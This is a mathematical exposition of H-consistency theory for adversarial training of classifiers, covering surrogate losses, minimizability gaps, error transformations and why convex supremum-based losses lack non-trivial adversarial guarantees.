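# H-consistency of adversarial training: does minimising a surrogate loss over a restricted class reach the best adversarial risk in that class?

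## What does adversarial training minimise, and against what should it be judged?

Adversarial training aims to fit classifiers whose answers do not change when an input is altered in small, deliberately chosen ways. The need for it became clear in image recognition, where a change too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. For each training example, the procedure looks for the most damaging change an adversary could make within a fixed limit, then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the changed input. This loss is a surrogate for the error rate under attack, which is too hard to minimise directly. The model comes from a limited family H, such as linear functions or networks with bounded weights. H-consistency theory studies whether minimising the surrogate loss over H also minimises the error rate under attack over H.

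### Errors under attack

The basic setting is binary classification. An input x is a vector of numbers, its label y is +1 or −1, and the pairs (x, y) come from an unknown probability distribution. A classifier is a function h that gives each input a real-valued score, whose sign is the predicted label. The margin, y·h(x), is positive when the score has the correct sign, and it grows as a correct score moves further from zero.

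The adversary sees x and may replace it by any x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ, where γ is the perturbation radius. These points form a ball around x whose shape depends on the norm. The Euclidean norm gives a round ball. The ℓ∞ norm, a common choice for images, limits the change in each coordinate separately and gives a cube. The adversarial zero-one loss is then

ℓ_γ(h, x, y) = 1 if y·h(x′) ≤ 0 for some x′ in the ball, and 0 otherwise,

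and the adversarial risk R_γ(h) is its expected value over the distribution of (x, y). The loss equals 1 if h misclassifies x itself. It also equals 1 if h classifies x correctly but its decision boundary passes within γ of x, so the adversarial risk is never below the ordinary error rate.

A score of exactly zero counts as an error, so the function that is zero everywhere has adversarial risk 1, worse than always guessing +1 or always guessing −1. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral thesis that collects much of the work on this subject, treats a zero score as a prediction of +1 under the ordinary zero-one loss but still counts it as an error under the adversarial loss.

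The ordinary loss at x depends on h only through h(x), whereas the adversarial loss depends on the values of h throughout the ball around x. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason the classical results on surrogate losses, and their proof techniques, do not carry over to the adversarial case.

### The surrogate

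A learner cannot follow the gradient of ℓ_γ, because a small change in the weights of h almost always leaves the loss at 0 or at 1; and exact minimisation is NP-hard for most families of interest. So the learner minimises something else. The usual starting point is a margin loss φ, a function that turns the margin into a penalty. Taking the worst penalty over the ball gives the supremum-based surrogate

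φ̃(h, x, y) = sup φ(y·h(x′)) over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work follows. For a model with parameters θ and a general loss L, they minimise over θ the expectation of

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed perturbations δ.

They usually take L to be the cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss when there are two labels and a single score. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains it. For the attack they used projected gradient descent, which moves the input in steps that raise the loss and pulls it back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. For neural networks this search finds the maximum only approximately, but the theory of surrogate losses assumes the inner maximum is exact.

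Mądry and colleagues guarantee for this formulation that no allowed attack fools the model if the risk in the outer problem nearly vanishes. For margin losses that are at least 1 whenever the margin is zero or negative, this follows because the surrogate is never smaller than ℓ_γ, so a surrogate risk of 0.01 caps the adversarial risk at 0.01. In practice, the risk can be far from zero. Their best network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, kept an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, but on CIFAR10, small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46%. An upper bound on the risk is of little use when more than half of the attacked images are misclassified, and it does not settle whether a different loss would have led to a better network of the same kind.

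### The worst perturbation and the linear case

The supremum looks awkward, but for any non-increasing φ it has a simple form. Let m be the smallest margin y·h(x′) in the ball. Every other point of the ball has a margin of at least m, hence a penalty of at most φ(m), and the point with margin m attains that penalty. Therefore

sup φ(y·h(x′)) = φ(min y·h(x′)).

(For continuous h the minimum exists, since the ball is closed and bounded.) Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use this identity for linear classifiers and for networks. The adversary need not know which non-increasing loss the learner has chosen, because the same x′ is the most damaging for the hinge loss, the logistic loss and the adversarial zero-one loss.

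For a linear function h(x) = w·x + b one can write the minimum down. Moving x by δ changes the margin by y·(w·δ). By Hölder's inequality this change is no lower than −γ‖w‖, and some δ of length γ reaches that value, provided that one measures w in the dual norm. If the adversary's limit is in the ℓp norm, the dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and an ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation goes with the ℓ1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute weights. The surrogate becomes

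φ̃(h, x, y) = φ(y(w·x + b) − γ‖w‖).

The attack lowers every margin by the same amount, γ‖w‖, whatever the input and whatever the label.

A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = 0 gives the input x = (0, 0.2), labelled +1, a score of 0.8. The Euclidean norm of w is 5, so an adversary limited to γ = 0.1 in that norm can lower the score by at most 0.5. It does so by moving x by (−0.06, −0.08), against the direction of w, to (−0.06, 0.12), where the score is −0.18 + 0.48 = 0.3. The classifier is still correct everywhere in the ball, so ℓ_γ is 0, but the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), rises from 0.2 to 0.7. With the same γ in the ℓ∞ norm, the adversary could lower the score by 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The classifier would still be robustly correct at x, with a margin of 0.1, but the hinge loss would be 0.9.

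The penalty of 0.7 depends on the scale of w. Multiplying w by 10/3 raises the adversarial margin to 1 and reduces the hinge loss to zero, but the decision boundary does not move and ℓ_γ does not change. ℓ_γ depends on how the distance from x to the boundary, here 0.8/5 = 0.16, compares with γ. Unless ‖w‖ is limited, a learner can therefore lower the surrogate loss on this point by enlarging w, without making the classifier more robust. So the lowest surrogate risk depends on limits that may not affect the adversarial zero-one loss at all.

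Networks have no such closed formula. If a network has one hidden layer, output weights whose absolute values sum to at most Λ, and hidden weight vectors of dual norm at most W, its score changes by at most ΛWγ within the ball. The adversarial margin is then at least y·h(x) − ΛWγ. This lower bound is usually pessimistic because it assumes that the same perturbation changes every hidden unit as much as its weights permit.

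### The losses and the families

Five margin losses recur in the theory. The last three columns of the table give their values on the Euclidean example at the unattacked margin of 0.8, the attacked margin of 0.3, and −1.3, the attacked margin if the same input is labelled −1. The sigmoid values are for k = 1 and the ρ-margin values for ρ = 0.5.

| Loss | φ(t) | Convex | t = 0.8 | t = 0.3 | t = −1.3 |
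|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | yes | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.30 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−t)) | yes | 0.54 | 0.80 | 2.22 |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | yes | 0.45 | 0.74 | 3.67 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(kt), k > 0 | no | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1.86 |
| ρ-margin | min(1, max(0, 1 − t/ρ)), ρ > 0 | no | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

All five losses are non-increasing, so the identity above applies to each. They are also at least 1 for margins of zero or below; the logistic loss uses a base-2 logarithm so that its value at zero is exactly 1. They differ most on errors, where the convex losses grow without limit as the margin becomes more negative, the sigmoid loss stays below 2, and the ρ-margin loss equals 1, as the zero-one loss does.

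Two lines of results use the same names for different families of functions. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues take linear functions with a weight vector of norm exactly 1 and no bias. *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2022) derives bounds for linear functions and one-hidden-layer networks. Zhong's thesis, which restates that work, defines both families with bounded weights and a bounded bias. In the table, (t)₊ is max(t, 0), the rectified linear unit (ReLU), and the weight limits in the 2022 rows are in the dual norm.

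| Hypothesis set H | h(x) | Limits | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unit norm | w·x | ‖w‖ = 1, no bias | 2021 |
| Generalised linear | g(w·x) + b, g non-decreasing | ‖w‖ = 1, b between −G and G | 2021 |
| ReLU network without bias | Σ uⱼ(wⱼ·x)₊ | ‖u‖₁ ≤ Λ, ‖wⱼ‖ ≤ W | 2021, early version |
| Linear, bounded | w·x + b | ‖w‖ ≤ W, b between −B and B | 2022 |
| ReLU network with bias | Σ uⱼ(wⱼ·x + b)₊ | ‖u‖₁ ≤ Λ, ‖wⱼ‖ ≤ W, b between −B and B | 2022 |

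The conference version of the 2021 paper uses a multi-layer network instead of the one-hidden-layer network. In both lines of work, the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and γ is between 0 and 1.

A theorem about one kind of linear function does not automatically hold for the other. With unit-norm weights and inputs of length at most 1, no score exceeds 1, so in the Euclidean norm no adversarial margin exceeds 1 − γ. The supremum-based hinge loss is therefore at least γ on every example, even for a classifier that never errs under attack. In the bounded family, a large enough W removes this lower bound. The bounded family also contains constant functions, including the zero function, which the unit-norm family does not contain.

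### Two yardsticks

Once H is fixed, no training method can do better than the best-in-class adversarial risk, R_γ(H), which is the infimum of R_γ(h) over all h in H. (It is an infimum because functions in H may approach the value without any of them attaining it.) The adversarial Bayes risk, R_γ(all), is the same infimum taken over all measurable functions, which in practice means all functions. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) judges surrogates against the adversarial Bayes risk, and proves that for the ρ-margin loss the lowest supremum-based surrogate risk over all functions equals it.

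The distance between a trained classifier h and the adversarial Bayes risk splits into two parts:

R_γ(h) − R_γ(all) = [R_γ(h) − R_γ(H)] + [R_γ(H) − R_γ(all)].

The bracket that contains h is the estimation error. The other is the approximation error, the price of having chosen H.

A distribution on three points of the line illustrates both approximation error and estimation error. Let x = −0.5 with label +1 have probability 0.40, x = 0 with label −1 have probability 0.25, and x = 0.5 with label +1 have probability 0.35. Let γ = 0.1, and let H be the bounded linear functions with W = B = 1. A linear function on the line changes sign at most once, so it must be wrong on at least one of the three points. The middle point has the lowest probability, and a positive constant is wrong only there, so R_γ(H) = 0.25. An unrestricted function can be negative near 0 and positive elsewhere, so R_γ(all)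 = 0 and the approximation error is 0.25. Suppose that training returns h(x) = −x − 0.25. This function is robustly correct on the left and middle points but wrong on the right one, so its adversarial risk is 0.35 and its estimation error is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10.

When γ rises to 0.3, the ball around 0 overlaps both of the others. No function can then be robustly correct at 0 and also at −0.5 or 0.5, so the adversarial Bayes risk rises to 0.25, even though the labels contain no noise. The positive constant function attains this risk, so the approximation error of the same family drops to zero. The adversarial Bayes risk and the best adversarial risk in the family both depend on γ, and the gap between them can shrink as the adversary gets stronger.

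The approximation error depends only on H, the distribution and γ, not on h or φ, so no choice of surrogate could have removed the 0.25 in the first version of the example. That error comes from the choice of H and shouldn't count against the loss. A better surrogate might have reduced the estimation error, which makes it the fair test of a loss once H is given. The test is modest, because a surrogate can have zero estimation error and still leave the user with a classifier that fails a quarter of the time. The remedy in that case is a larger family.

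These risks are also expectations over the whole distribution, but a learner has only a finite sample. Yin and colleagues cite a network trained on CIFAR10 that had about 96% adversarial accuracy on its training images but only 47% on test images. Such a gap can arise under any loss, and the comparison of surrogates excludes it.

Zhong gives a more technical reason for staying inside H. A theorem might bound the excess zero-one risk by a function f of the excess surrogate risk. If both excesses are measured from the minimum over all functions, f is applied to a quantity that includes the surrogate's approximation error. That error can be positive even when the zero-one approximation error is zero, as with the unit-norm hinge loss, whose floor of γ disappears once other functions are available. If both excesses are measured from the minimum over H, then (leaving aside some correction terms)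 f is applied only to the surrogate's estimation error, and the zero-one approximation error is added outside f, unchanged. For the logistic loss in non-adversarial classification, the classical bound over all functions has f(t) = √(2t). A surrogate approximation error of 0.02 then allows an excess error rate of √0.04 = 0.2, even for a learner who has found the exact minimiser of the logistic risk in H.

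## When does minimising a surrogate over a class also minimise the real loss?

Training lowers a classifier's surrogate risk towards the lowest value in H. Whether its error rate under attack also falls to the lowest value in H depends on how the two losses are related. Four properties, which apply to any pair of losses, describe this relationship: Bayes-consistency, H-calibration, H-consistency and the H-consistency bound. R_sur(h) denotes the expected surrogate loss of h and R_tar(h) its expected target loss. For either risk, R(H) is the infimum over H and R(all) is the infimum over all measurable functions. The target is the zero-one loss in ordinary classification and ℓ_γ in the adversarial problem, with a margin loss φ and φ̃ as the respective surrogates.

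### With every function available

A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, for every distribution and every sequence of measurable functions h₁, h₂, …,

R_sur(hₙ) → R_sur(all) implies R_tar(hₙ) → R_tar(all).

A learner with no restriction on its functions can then trust the surrogate in the limit. To check the property directly one would have to consider every distribution and every sequence, so the usual method is to look at one input at a time. Let η(x) be the probability that the input x has label +1. The conditional risk of h at x is

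C(h, x) = η(x)·ℓ(h, x, +1) + (1 − η(x))·ℓ(h, x, −1),

and its average over x is the risk R(h). Write C(H, x) for the lowest conditional risk that functions in H achieve or approach at x. The difference ΔC(h, x) = C(h, x) − C(H, x) is the conditional regret of h at x.

A surrogate is H-calibrated if, for every x, η and ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every h in H with surrogate regret below δ at x has target regret below ε there. Suppose η = 0.7 and H can give x any score s. For s between −1 and 1, the conditional hinge risk is 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3(1 + s) = 1 − 0.4s. Its lowest value is 0.6, at s = 1. Every score of zero or below has a hinge risk of at least 1, and so a regret of at least 0.4. Any score with hinge regret below 0.4 is therefore positive, so it predicts the more likely label and has no zero-one regret.

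The same argument works for any convex φ whose slope at zero is negative. If η > 1/2, the conditional risk is a convex function of s that falls as s increases from zero, so it is at least φ(0) for every s ≤ 0 and below φ(0) for some positive s. The argument therefore covers the hinge, logistic and exponential losses in ordinary classification.

Unlike Bayes-consistency, H-calibration takes account of the family, but it concerns single inputs and does not directly guarantee anything about risks. For the ordinary zero-one loss over all measurable functions, calibration and consistency are equivalent, a result Zhong credits to Tong Zhang (2004), Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) and Steinwart (2007). Zhang studied how close minimisers of convex surrogates come to the lowest possible error rate. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe turned this into a general method for bounding the excess zero-one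 risk by the excess risk of a margin loss, for any distribution. The equivalence holds because an unrestricted function can take its best value at each input without affecting its value anywhere else.

### With a restricted family

A linear function has no such freedom, because changing its score at one input changes its scores at others. Long and Servedio (2013) showed how much this can matter in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*. In their experiment, a linear rule assigned ten classes to random points in 100 dimensions, so some linear classifier made no errors. Each classifier had one linear scoring function per class and predicted the class with the highest score. They trained classifiers on 10,000 examples with two losses. The first was a sum of logistic losses, one for each class against the rest, and is Bayes-consistent. The second, the Crammer–Singer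 loss, is a hinge loss on the correct class's lead in score over its closest rival, and is not Bayes-consistent. Over five runs, the average test accuracy was 87.5% with the sum of logistic losses and 94.4% with the Crammer–Singer loss.

They attribute this result to how they generated the linear rule. Its weight matrix had rank two, so the weight vectors of several classes pointed in similar directions, and a good linear classifier had to give high scores to several classes at once. The Crammer–Singer loss is zero when the correct class scores at least 1 higher than every other class, but the sum of logistic losses penalises a high score for any wrong class, even when the correct class is well ahead.

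Long and Servedio concluded that one should judge a loss within the family the learner actually uses. In the two-class notation, a surrogate is H-consistent if, for every distribution and every sequence h₁, h₂, … in H,

R_sur(hₙ) → R_sur(H) implies R_tar(hₙ) → R_tar(H).

H-consistency gives a guarantee about risks, which H-calibration does not. The guarantee concerns the best risk in H, which Bayes-consistency does not address in general. If H contains all measurable functions, H-consistency and Bayes-consistency are the same.

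Their theorems concern a weaker property, realizable H-consistency, which requires that minimising the surrogate also minimises the real loss, but only when some classifier built from H makes no errors. They proved that the Crammer–Singer loss has this property for every family closed under scaling. If scoring functions make no errors, multiplying them by a large enough constant makes the correct class lead by at least 1 on all but a fraction ε/2 of the inputs. The loss is zero where the lead is at least 1, and at most 1 on the remaining inputs because the correct class still leads. The lowest surrogate risk in the family is therefore at most ε/2, so any classifier within ε/2 of the lowest has a surrogate risk of at most ε. Since the loss is at least 1 on every error, that classifier's error rate is also at most ε. The proof relies on arbitrarily large multiples of a function, which families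 with bounded weights do not contain.

For the sum of logistic losses over linear functions, they found a counterexample in the plane. It has eight classes, each a single point, equally spaced around the unit circle, with probabilities alternating between 1/20 and 1/5. A linear classifier can label all eight correctly, but the one with the lowest logistic risk mislabels all four of the less likely points, for an error rate of 1/5. More data would not help, because this classifier exactly minimises the logistic risk under the true distribution.

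Calibration does not explain the difference between the two losses. Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, pointed out that the Crammer–Singer loss is calibrated whenever one class has probability at least 1/2 at each input. In a realizable problem one class has probability 1, so both losses were calibrated on the distributions where only one of them succeeded. They traced the failure to a mismatch between the logistic loss and linear scores. The logistic loss is low when each scoring function is positive on its own class and negative on all others. But the region where one linear score is highest is in general a polytope, whose boundary a single linear function cannot follow.

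Their remedy kept the loss and changed the functions. For class y they used the score

f_y(x) = min over y′ ≠ y of [(w_y − w_y′)·x + b_y − b_y′],

the smallest lead of class y over any other class. It has the same parameters as the linear classifier and is non-negative exactly where y has the highest linear score. Minimising the same sum of logistic losses over these functions does reach the error rate of the best linear classifier, on every distribution that some linear classifier labels without error. In an example with four classes in the plane, accuracy rose from 0.886 to 0.986. H-consistency is therefore a property of a loss together with the functions over which one minimises it. The experiments in both papers used synthetic data with a perfect linear classifier, and neither paper considered an adversary, so they establish that the effect exists but not how common it is.

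H-consistency still leaves a practical question open, because it concerns limits. A learner stops at some point, perhaps with a surrogate estimation error of 0.01, and H-consistency puts no number on the target estimation error there. An H-consistency bound does. It is an inequality

R_tar(h) − R_tar(H) ≤ f(R_sur(h) − R_sur(H)) for every h in H,

with f non-decreasing. If f(0) = 0 and f is continuous at 0, the bound implies H-consistency. Awasthi and colleagues call a bound distribution-independent if one f serves for all distributions. (Zhang and Agarwal use "calibrated with respect to H" for an inequality of this kind, with an f that may depend on the distribution. That is a statement about risks, unlike the pointwise H-calibration defined above.)

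### The minimizability gap

Conditional risks are much easier to handle than risks, so proofs of such bounds start at a single input. The step from single inputs back to risks has a cost, because the function in H that does best at one input need not do best at another. The minimizability gap measures that cost:

M(H) = R(H) − E[C(H, x)],

where E is the average over x. To reach R(H), a learner must use one function everywhere. The expectation allows a different function at every input, so the gap is never negative.

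In the earlier example of three points on the line, with γ = 0.1, either the constant function 1 or the constant function −1 is robustly correct at each point taken alone, so the lowest conditional risk is zero at every point. The linear family's best-in-class adversarial risk was 0.25, so its gap for the adversarial zero-one loss is also 0.25.

With γ = 0.3, the adversarial Bayes risk is also 0.25 but the lowest conditional risks are still zero, so the gap is 0.25 even for the family of all measurable functions. This cannot happen with the ordinary zero-one loss, because an unrestricted function can predict the more likely label at every input. Mohri and Zhong (2026) note in *Linear-Core Surrogates* that the gap never exceeds the approximation error R(H) − R(all). This bound holds for losses whose gap over all functions is zero, but it fails for the adversarial loss with γ = 0.3, where the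 linear family has an approximation error of zero and a gap of 0.25.

The gap is useful because it turns an estimation error into an average of regrets. Adding it to the estimation error cancels R(H):

R(h) − R(H) + M(H) = R(h) − E[C(H, x)] = E[ΔC(h, x)].

This identity also explains why H-calibration does not always lead to H-consistency. Calibration gives a guarantee only at inputs where the surrogate regret is close to zero. As the surrogate estimation error tends to zero, the average surrogate regret tends to the gap M_sur(H). If this gap is positive, the regret cannot vanish at almost all inputs, and calibration guarantees nothing at the inputs where it remains. Zhong credits Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) with observing that H-calibration is necessary but not sufficient for H-consistency in the adversarial problem.

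### The general bound

The main theorem of Awasthi and colleagues starts from a comparison of regrets at single inputs. Suppose that there is a concave function Γ such that, for every h in H and every x,

ΔC_tar(h, x) ≤ Γ(ΔC_sur(h, x)).

Then every h in H satisfies

R_tar(h) − R_tar(H) + M_tar(H) ≤ Γ(R_sur(h) − R_sur(H) + M_sur(H)).

The proof takes three steps.

1. By the identity above, the left side is E[ΔC_tar(h, x)].
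2. By the assumption, this is at most E[Γ(ΔC_sur(h, x))].
3. Γ is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of Γ is at most Γ of the average, Γ(E[ΔC_sur(h, x)]). By the identity again, that is the right side.

The proof does not depend on the choice of losses, so the theorem covers the adversarial case without change. The pointwise inequality depends on the distribution only through η(x), so the bound holds for any distribution whose η satisfies the inequality, and for every distribution if the inequality holds for all η between 0 and 1. The paper also has a version that ignores target regrets of ε or less and adds ε to the right side of the bound. Another version applies a convex function Ψ to the target regret. If Ψ(ΔC_tar) ≤ ΔC_sur at each input, the corresponding inequality holds between the risks.

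Moving M_tar(H) to the right gives an upper bound on the target estimation error alone, Γ(R_sur(h) − R_sur(H) + M_sur(H)) − M_tar(H). If both gaps are zero, this is Γ of the surrogate estimation error. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) generalises the theorem by allowing an extra factor that depends on h inside Γ, and gives realizable problems as an example of zero gaps. Realizability has to hold for the surrogate as well as the target, because a linear classifier with bounded weights can make no errors and still have a positive hinge loss. If the surrogate gap is positive, the bound may allow a positive target error even at the exact surrogate minimum. A learner can do little about this, since the gap depends on H and the unknown distribution, and Awasthi and colleagues say one cannot hope to estimate or minimise it.

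### The hinge loss with a bounded bias

To apply the theorem one needs a Γ, and for the ordinary zero-one loss there is a recipe. If H contains functions of both signs at every input, the zero-one regret of h at x is zero when h predicts the likelier label, and |2η(x) − 1| when it does not. Call the second value t. By symmetry it is enough to consider η = (1 + t)/2, where +1 is the likelier label. The error transformation is then

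T(t) is the infimum of ΔC_sur(h, x) over all x and all h in H with h(x) < 0, at η = (1 + t)/2.

T(t) is the smallest surrogate regret that a function in H can have while making a mistake of size t. If T is convex and T(0) = 0, it can serve as Ψ. If T is also invertible, its inverse is the required Γ.

Take the hinge loss and the bounded linear functions, with weight limit W and bias limit B. At an input x, their scores range from −A to A, where A = W‖x‖ + B. For a score s between −1 and 1 the conditional hinge risk is 1 − ts. The lowest value within reach is 1 − t·min{A, 1}. Scores with the wrong sign cost more than 1, but come as close to 1 as one likes. The smallest regret of a mistake at x is therefore t·min{A, 1}. This is lowest at x = 0, where the weights have no effect and A = B, so

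T(t) = min{B, 1}·t.

For B = 0.5, the inverse is Γ(s) = 2s, so the zero-one estimation error plus its gap is at most twice the sum of the hinge estimation error and its gap. When B is 1 or more, the factor is 1.

The factor of 2 cannot be reduced. Suppose all the probability lies at x = 0 with η = 0.7, so that both gaps are zero. The lowest hinge risk in H is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.8, at b = 0.5. A function with b = −0.01 has a hinge risk of 0.7 × 1.01 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 1.004, so its hinge estimation error is 0.204. It predicts −1, which gives an error rate of 0.7 when the lowest possible is 0.3. Its zero-one estimation error is therefore 0.4, just under the limit of 2 × 0.204 = 0.408. Awasthi and colleagues prove more generally that whenever T is convex and T(0) = 0, no other function gives a tighter bound that holds for all distributions.

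The factor depends on both the loss and the family. With B = 0.5, the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.5 has T(t) = t, so its factor is 1. At the same B, the sigmoid loss with k = 1 has a factor of 1/tanh(0.5), about 2.16. For one-hidden-layer networks, ΛB replaces B in these formulas, where Λ limits the output weights.

### Why smooth losses have weaker bounds

For small errors, the exponential loss gives a weaker bound than the hinge loss. If H allows large enough scores, the lowest conditional exponential risk at η = (1 + t)/2 is √(1 − t²), while a score just below zero has a conditional risk of about 1. So T(t) = 1 − √(1 − t²), which is close to t²/2 for small t, and Γ(s) is at most √(2s). When both gaps are zero, a surrogate estimation error of 0.0001 bounds the zero-one estimation error by about 0.014, over a hundred times the hinge bound with B ≥ 1. Halving the bound requires cutting the surrogate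 error to a quarter.

The reason lies in inputs whose labels are almost evenly split. If +1 is more probable than −1 by a small amount t, the best score under the exponential loss is about t. A small negative score is then nearly as good, although its sign is wrong. Under the hinge loss the best score is 1 however small t is, and a score with the wrong sign gives a regret proportional to t. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves the square-root rate for smooth margin losses in general, under mild conditions.

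Mohri and Zhong avoid this problem with a loss that is a straight line of slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1, joined to smooth tails on both sides. Its derivative is continuous everywhere, yet T(t) is at least t, as for the hinge loss. The result applies to ordinary classification with families that can give every input any score, which excludes linear functions with bounded weights.

How much the square root matters in practice also depends on optimisation. By the rates Mohri and Zhong cite, n steps of a gradient method bring a smooth convex loss, such as the logistic loss, to within order 1/n of its minimum, but the hinge loss only to within order 1/√n. If the gaps are zero, the square-root bound for the logistic loss and the linear bound for the hinge loss both give a zero-one error of order 1/√n. So the linear bound alone is not a reason to prefer the hinge loss. The new loss would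 combine the faster optimisation rate with a linear bound, giving an error of order 1/n.

### Regret under attack

The adversarial zero-one loss at x depends on all the scores in the ball of radius γ around x. Suppose that H is symmetric, meaning that it contains −h whenever it contains h, and that some function in H keeps one sign throughout the ball. Let p = max(η, 1 − η) be the probability of the more likely label at x. There are then three cases.

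| Scores of h in the ball around x | Conditional risk | Conditional regret | Regret when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change sign, or include zero | 1 | p | 0.7 |
| Robustly wrong: always the sign of the less likely label | p | 2p − 1 | 0.4 |
| Robustly right: always the sign of the likelier label | 1 − p | 0 | 0 |

If a score changes sign within the adversary's reach, it counts as an error for both labels, because the adversary can move the input to a point where the sign is wrong. This is worse than a score that robustly predicts the less likely label, which is correct when that label occurs. This case does not exist in ordinary classification.

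If every function in H changes sign in the ball around x, the lowest conditional risk at x is 1 and every function has zero regret there. For linear functions without a bias, this happens at any input within γ of the origin. It can't happen for the family with a bias, because that family includes constant functions, which never change sign.

The error transformation now has to allow for two kinds of mistake, since a target regret of t can come from a sign change with p = t or from a robustly wrong prediction with p = (1 + t)/2. Awasthi and colleagues define one infimum for each:

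- T₁(t) is the infimum of ΔC_φ̃(h, x) at η = t, over all x and all h in H whose scores change sign or include zero in the ball around x, for t between 1/2 and 1.
- T₂(t) is the infimum of ΔC_φ̃(h, x) at η = (1 + t)/2, over all x and all h in H whose scores are negative throughout the ball, for t between 0 and 1.

T₁ leaves out any x at which every function in H changes sign. A sign change always has a target regret of at least 1/2, so for smaller t the definition continues T₁ as a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to T₁(1/2) at t = 1/2. The adversarial error transformation is the smaller of the two, T(t) = min{T₁(t), T₂(t)}. If it is convex and T(0) = 0, then for every h in H and every distribution

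T(R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) + M_γ(H)) ≤ R_φ̃(h) − R_φ̃(H) + M_φ̃(H).

When T₂ is nowhere larger than T₁, this bound too is the best possible for all distributions together.

The supremum-based hinge loss shows how much the two infima can differ. Let H be the bounded linear functions with B = 1, and let t = 0.7. In the sign-change case, η is 0.7. The zero function has a conditional risk of 1 because its surrogate loss is 1 under either label. The constant function 1 has the lowest conditional risk, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so T₁(0.7) = 0.4. In the robustly wrong case, η is 0.85. The lowest conditional risk is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, and a constant just below zero has a conditional risk of about 1, so T₂(0.7) = 0.7. The bound has to use the smaller value, 0.4, because a function can have a target regret of 0.7 with a surrogate regret of only 0.4.

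Whether the bound is informative then depends on T₁ at t = 1/2, where the two labels are equally likely. In ordinary classification, every prediction at such an input has zero regret, so the surrogate need not distinguish between scores there. In adversarial classification, a function whose score changes sign under perturbation has a target regret of 1/2, and a function whose score keeps one sign has none. If a sign change at such an input can have zero surrogate regret, T₁(1/2) is zero and so is T on the interval from 0 to 1/2. The bound then does not rule out a target estimation error of up to 1/2, however well the learner minimises the surrogate.

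## Why do the usual convex losses carry no general guarantee?

When an input's two labels are equally likely, the zero function has the lowest conditional risk under every supremum-based surrogate that uses a convex, non-increasing loss. But the zero function's adversarial zero-one loss at that input is 1. A learner can therefore minimise the hinge, logistic or exponential surrogate exactly and still have an adversarial risk 1/2 higher than the best in the class.

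Awasthi, Frank and colleagues turned this into a theorem. It assumes that H contains the zero function and that there is at least one "distinguishing" input x₀, meaning that some function in H is positive throughout the ball of radius γ around x₀ and another is negative throughout it. Under these assumptions, no surrogate φ̃ with φ convex and non-increasing is H-calibrated with respect to ℓ_γ. The result holds for perturbations in any ℓp norm.

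The assumptions are weak enough that many common families satisfy them. Bounded linear functions do because they include zero and constants of both signs, and the usual ReLU networks and the family of all measurable functions do too. If a symmetric family has no distinguishing input, every function in it has zero adversarial regret everywhere, so every surrogate is trivially calibrated.

### One input with evenly split labels

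The proof needs only one distribution. Put all the probability at x₀, with η = 1/2, and let m and M be the smallest and largest scores of h in the ball around x₀. The surrogate loss is φ(m) if the label is +1 and φ(−M) if it is −1. The surrogate risk of h is therefore

½φ(m) + ½φ(−M) ≥ φ((m − M)/2) ≥ φ(0).

The first inequality follows from convexity, and the second holds because m ≤ M and φ is non-increasing. The zero function has m = M = 0 and attains φ(0), so its surrogate estimation error is zero.

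The zero function has an adversarial risk of 1, since a score of zero counts as an error under both labels. A function that is positive throughout the ball is wrong only when the label is −1, so its adversarial risk is 1/2, and no function does better. The zero function therefore has a target estimation error of 1/2 even though its surrogate estimation error is zero, so H-calibration fails at x₀. H-consistency also fails, because a sequence in which every hₙ is the zero function has no surrogate estimation error but never approaches the best adversarial risk.

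The 2022 work on H-consistency bounds extended the negative result to bounds. In Zhong's restatement, supremum-based convex losses have no non-trivial adversarial bound, under mild assumptions that most families used in practice satisfy. The same distribution shows what "non-trivial" rules out. Suppose that, for every distribution, the target estimation error is at most f of the surrogate estimation error, where f is non-decreasing. The zero function forces f(0) ≥ 1/2, so f(t) ≥ 1/2 for every t. The correction terms don't change this, because both minimizability gaps are zero when all the probability lies at one input.

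A guarantee that the adversarial risk is at most 1/2 is of little use. If H contains constant functions of both signs, the one with the sign of the more common label already meets that bound on any distribution, without training.

For the hinge loss one can work out the whole bound. Take the bounded linear functions with B ≥ 1. A sign change then has T₁(t) = 2t − 1 for t between 1/2 and 1, and a robustly wrong prediction has T₂(t) = t. The smaller of the two, continued to the left of 1/2, is T(t) = max(0, 2t − 1). The general theorem then gives, apart from the gaps,

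target estimation error ≤ 1/2 + ½ · (surrogate estimation error).

The zero function attains equality at a single input for every η from 1/2 to 1.

### What the surrogates reward

Suppose h has the same score s everywhere in the ball. Raising s above zero lowers the loss when the label is +1 and raises it when the label is −1. For a convex loss, the increase is at least as large as the decrease, so with evenly split labels the average loss is lowest at s = 0. But scores near zero are vulnerable to attack, because a small perturbation may change their sign.

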